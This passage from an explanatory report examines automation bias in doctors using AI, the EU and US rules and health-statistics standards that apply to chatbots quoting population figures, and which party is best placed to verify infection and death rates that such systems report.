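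Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer also seems to help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, reports on nearly 800 people who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Wrong advice with a fluent explanation reduced laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. But physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgment. This may partly explain why the physicians in Pakistan did worse, since they could consult ChatGPT at any point.

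A doctor could apply this to a figure by writing down an expected range before asking the system. A doctor who had written "under 5%, because it's May" would be more likely to question an answer of 20%. No trial described here has tested this with population figures, and Morgan and colleagues' survey suggests that doctors' expected ranges would often be too high.

Taking more time might make experts' errors smaller but not less frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up a correct judgment for a wrong AI suggestion about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. The researchers had too little data to test this with formal statistics.

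The clinic can also reduce how much it checks. Suppose its doctors confirm any positive test that has less than an 80% chance of being right. With the test in the first table, the chance reaches 80% when 9.1% of tested patients have influenza. Mistaking a rate of 15% for 20% wouldn't change whether the doctors confirm a positive test, but mistaking 2.5% for 20% would lead them to skip a confirmatory test they should have done. They therefore need to verify only whether the rate is clearly above or below 9%.

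### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides most duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. In medicine, the most demanding duties apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines describe two routes to this status. The first covers AI in products that need a third-party safety assessment, and the second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act.

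AI-enabled medical devices mostly take the first route. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, only a narrow group that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside it. Industry associations had asked for a separate path under medical-device law alone, but legislators rejected this in May 2026. The list for the second route includes systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch ambulances or triage emergency patients, according to Osborne Clarke, another law firm.

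A tool that only reports population figures probably falls outside both the EU's medical-device rules and the AI Act's definition of a "safety component". Under the EU guidance MDCG 2019-11, software is a medical device only if it serves individual patients, which excludes software intended only to aggregate population data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrowed the definition of "safety component". An AI component now qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, so one meant solely to assist users or save time does not.

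The answer can change when someone builds the same figure into another system. Software that combines the infection rate with a patient's test result and displays "91% likely to have influenza" gives information about one patient and may well be a medical device. If the rate feeds a hospital's triage system, the whole system would be high-risk under the draft guidelines that Osborne Clarke discusses. A hospital that builds such a system from a general-purpose chatbot may also become a provider. The law firm CMS (2026) gives the example of a company whose recruiters build an agent to rank job candidates, and the same reasoning would apply to ranking emergency patients.

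High-risk AI systems require human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The provider must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen but cannot give a doctor more than ten minutes per patient. The trial in Pakistan supports this criticism, because physicians who had learned to evaluate AI output critically still accepted wrong advice. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute in Germany, said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light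 on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to begin for Annex III systems in August 2026, but legislators postponed them to December 2, 2027, because standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028, according to CMS. Medical-device law already applies.

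One provision of the AI Act applies to a hospital whose doctors ask a chatbot for infection rates. It originally required every provider and deployer to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. The European Union's July amendment requires them only to take measures to support that understanding. A hospital could comply by holding a training session, without requiring anyone to check the chatbot's figures.

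### What US law requires

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from FDA regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional rather than a patient, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must work with medical information such as patient records, studies or guidelines. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026.

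A tool that only looks up infection or death rates is closer to a reference book than a medical device, so the FDA would probably not regulate it. If the tool also recommended treatment, its developer could seek the exemption by showing the sources. The requirement to show sources assumes that a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation will judge it independently. Chanda and colleagues' results cast doubt on this assumption, because physicians resisted wrong answers least when the sources appeared to support those answers.

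Federal agencies have separate rules for the AI they use themselves. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, and oversight by trained people. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as health, safety or civil rights.

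It is unclear whether that definition covers population figures. A system that codes death certificates influences budgets and treatment guidelines, but usually through several later decisions, so an agency could reasonably conclude that the system's output is not the principal basis for any of them. An agency could conclude the same about a public chatbot such as America.gov. The memorandum does not bind private hospitals or state health departments.

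### Health guidance and statistical standards

WHO's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which include chatbots that handle text and images, warns of automation bias and recommends that governments require independent audits of widely used models after release. The guidance is only advisory, and it mainly concerns clinical care rather than whether a chatbot has quoted a mortality table correctly.

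The Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER), which WHO and academic researchers published in 2016, contain an 18-item checklist for anyone who publishes estimates of health indicators. Under these guidelines, publishers should define the indicator, population and period, list the data sources, explain each step of the calculation, report the uncertainty and say how to obtain the computer code. An AI system's answer of "about 1,200 deaths" with no source or method would fail most of these items.

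GATHER has no enforcement body, and its drafters intended it for published studies, typically ones that compare several countries or years. It covers how estimates are reported, not whether they are correct, so a well-documented estimate can still be wrong, as India argued about WHO's figure for COVID-19. An operator can still use the checklist to question an AI system, starting with which data it used and how uncertain the result is.

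The UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics apply more to statistical offices than to users. Under the principles, offices should explain their sources and methods, and they may comment on the misuse and wrong interpretation of statistics. The principles do not require offices to look for misuse, nor do they give offices the power to correct someone else's chatbot.

Guidance on AI in official statistics mostly concerns how statistical offices use the technology in their own work. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, for example, has guidance for organizations that use models, including AI, to produce statistics. *Generative AI and official statistics* (Choi, Kipkeeva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 41 national and international statistical organizations, of which only 5% were not using or trying out AI and 46% were using or testing it to process data.

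Choi and colleagues warn that AI outputs can be hard to trace back to their inputs, which threatens accuracy and trust. They also describe how the Australian Bureau of Statistics used language models to help update its occupation codes, disclosed this in the published draft, and explained how people had reviewed the work. An office that uses AI to code causes of death could do the same, and operators would then know when two apparently separate figures might share an error.

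The main rules compare as follows for a tool that reports population figures and nothing else:

| Rule or standard | Whom it addresses | Does it reach the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers | Probably not, unless the tool is part of a high-risk system |
| AI Act, understanding of AI | All providers and deployers | Yes, but it requires no check of figures |
| EU medical-device law | Manufacturers | Probably not |
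| FDA rules on clinical software | Developers | Probably not |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Only if a high-impact decision rests mainly on the output |
| WHO guidance on large models | Governments, developers and health services | Yes in part, but it is voluntary |
| GATHER | Publishers of health estimates | Only in spirit, and it is voluntary |
| UN Fundamental Principles | Statistical offices | Only through the office's right to comment |

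None of these rules clearly requires anyone to check that the 20% in the influenza case was current. They mainly cover devices that assess a patient and offices that publish statistics, and the AI system is not clearly either one. The doctor and the hospital still have general duties of care, but a court would usually consider them only after a patient had been harmed.

There is a case for leaving the gap open. Doctors have always taken infection rates from newsletters, textbooks and colleagues, and no regulator checks those. Regulating every source of statistics as a medical device would also make current figures harder to get, and doctors might rely instead on memory, which Morgan and colleagues found to be poor. Requiring each figure to appear with its source, place and date would be far less burdensome than full regulation and would have revealed the problem with the February page.

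### Who is best placed to check

The duty could fall on any of five parties:

| Party | Access to data | Independence | Skill | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sees the system's searches and logs, but few local records | Low, because it sells the system | Knows the software better than the statistics | Depends on contracts and product law |
| Deploying institution | Has its own records, and logs if the contract provides them | Moderate, because it chose the system | Can employ an epidemiologist if it is large enough | Owes its patients a duty of care |
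| Operator | Sees the reply and any link | Has no stake in the system, but is open to automation bias | Knows the patient, but may misread rates | Answers professionally for the decision |
| Statistical office | Has the definitions, revisions and unpublished detail | High towards the developer, low towards its own figures | Highest for statistics | Rarely any for treatment |
| Outside auditor | Sees what the others hand over | High, if the developer does not choose or pay it | Varies | Usually limited by contract |

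Only the developer can repair the system for everyone. It can make the software show where each figure came from and keep a log that others can inspect. But it doesn't know whether the doctor needs a rate for a county, a clinic or an age group, and it has a commercial interest in reporting few errors.

In Europe, liability may give developers a stronger incentive to verify figures. The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, but its preamble says that information is not one. If an AI system quotes an outdated infection rate, a developer could argue that the software worked and the information was wrong, while a patient could argue that the software is meant to choose a current source. Courts will have to decide between these arguments.

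Making each operator responsible for a full check would take a lot of time. If 200 doctors in a hospital each spent five minutes a day verifying the local influenza rate, they would use nearly 17 hours of doctors' time every day. One epidemiologist could verify the rate in half an hour each week and post it, with its date and denominator, where every doctor can see it. The epidemiologist would also know the difference between the share of tests that are positive and the share of patients who are infected.

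The deploying institution is therefore best placed to take on the main duty of verification. It chooses the system, can demand logs in the contract, and is legally responsible to the patients. It can list the figures its staff use often, have a qualified person verify them, and tell staff not to base a treatment on any other AI-supplied figure until someone has opened the source. But it may not want to find fault with a system it has paid for. An outside auditor can test whether the institution's checks work by drawing a random sample of past replies, using the method described earlier for death certificates.

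This arrangement suits a large hospital better than a village clinic or a small relief agency, which may have no epidemiologist. A local health department could verify common rates for all the clinics in its area. CDC already refers clinicians to the health department when a positive influenza test is doubtful. In an emergency abroad, the agency coordinating relief could do the same for death tolls.

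The operator would still have to confirm that the figure fits the patient or decision at hand, a smaller duty that nobody else can perform. In the influenza case, this means checking the place, date and group of people that the rate describes, which a doctor can do in under a minute if the system displays them.

More checkers help only if they check different things. If three people each catch 65% of errors independently, about 4% get through (0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35). But if all three check a figure of 20% against the same outdated February page, which also lists 20%, they will all miss the error. Each person may also assume that another has checked the figure. The institution should therefore record who checks the source, who checks the date and definition, and who decides whether the figure applies to the patient.

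### Should statistical offices monitor chatbots?

The OECD proposes a larger role for national statistical offices. It argues that the quality of a statistic now depends on every step between the office and the reader, so someone has to oversee those steps. Offices would publish data in forms that AI systems can read reliably and monitor how chatbots and other services restate their figures. They would also set standards for unofficial data that governments use in public decisions.

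The proposal has a practical advantage because the office knows the correct figures and can tell immediately when a chatbot has given last year's rate or confused deaths in a county with deaths of its residents. A hospital would discover such an error only if it checked that figure, whereas an office could warn every user. The OECD adds that readers may lose their basis for trusting a number when the chatbot doesn't name the institution that produced it. It also says there is no clear evidence yet on whether AI raises or lowers trust in official statistics.

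The first objection is that testing would take too much staff time. If an office tested five chatbots on 1,000 important figures each month, with ten wordings of each question, it would have 50,000 replies to check. Software could compare most of them with the official table, but if 4% of the replies each needed three minutes of a person's judgment, the work would take 100 hours a month. An office would struggle to find that time after staff cuts like those at the US health department.

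A random sample would be much cheaper. The office could estimate a chatbot's error rate to within about five percentage points by checking 400 replies a month. The US Digital Corps pilot showed that a small team can run such a test. The office would not catch every wrong figure this way, so it would need to separately test the few figures used most in medical decisions.

Monitoring would still miss many of the answers people read. An office can see the replies to its own test questions but not a doctor's private conversation, in which an earlier message may have changed the answer. Developers also update their systems often, so a good test result may not hold a few months later.

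The objection that statistical offices lack the remit is harder to answer, because they exist to produce statistics and most have no authority over technology companies. The UN principles let them comment on misuse, so they could publish a list of common errors, but ordering a developer to fix those errors would require a new law. Where the government runs its own chatbot, one public body would also have to criticize another.

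An office could also misuse the role, even with good intentions. If it marks every departure from its own table as an error, it will count a chatbot as wrong for reporting a serious challenge to an official figure, such as the critics' lower rate of US maternal deaths. The office should therefore assess only whether a chatbot has correctly restated a figure that it attributes to the office, including the date and definition, and leave others to judge whether the figure is right.
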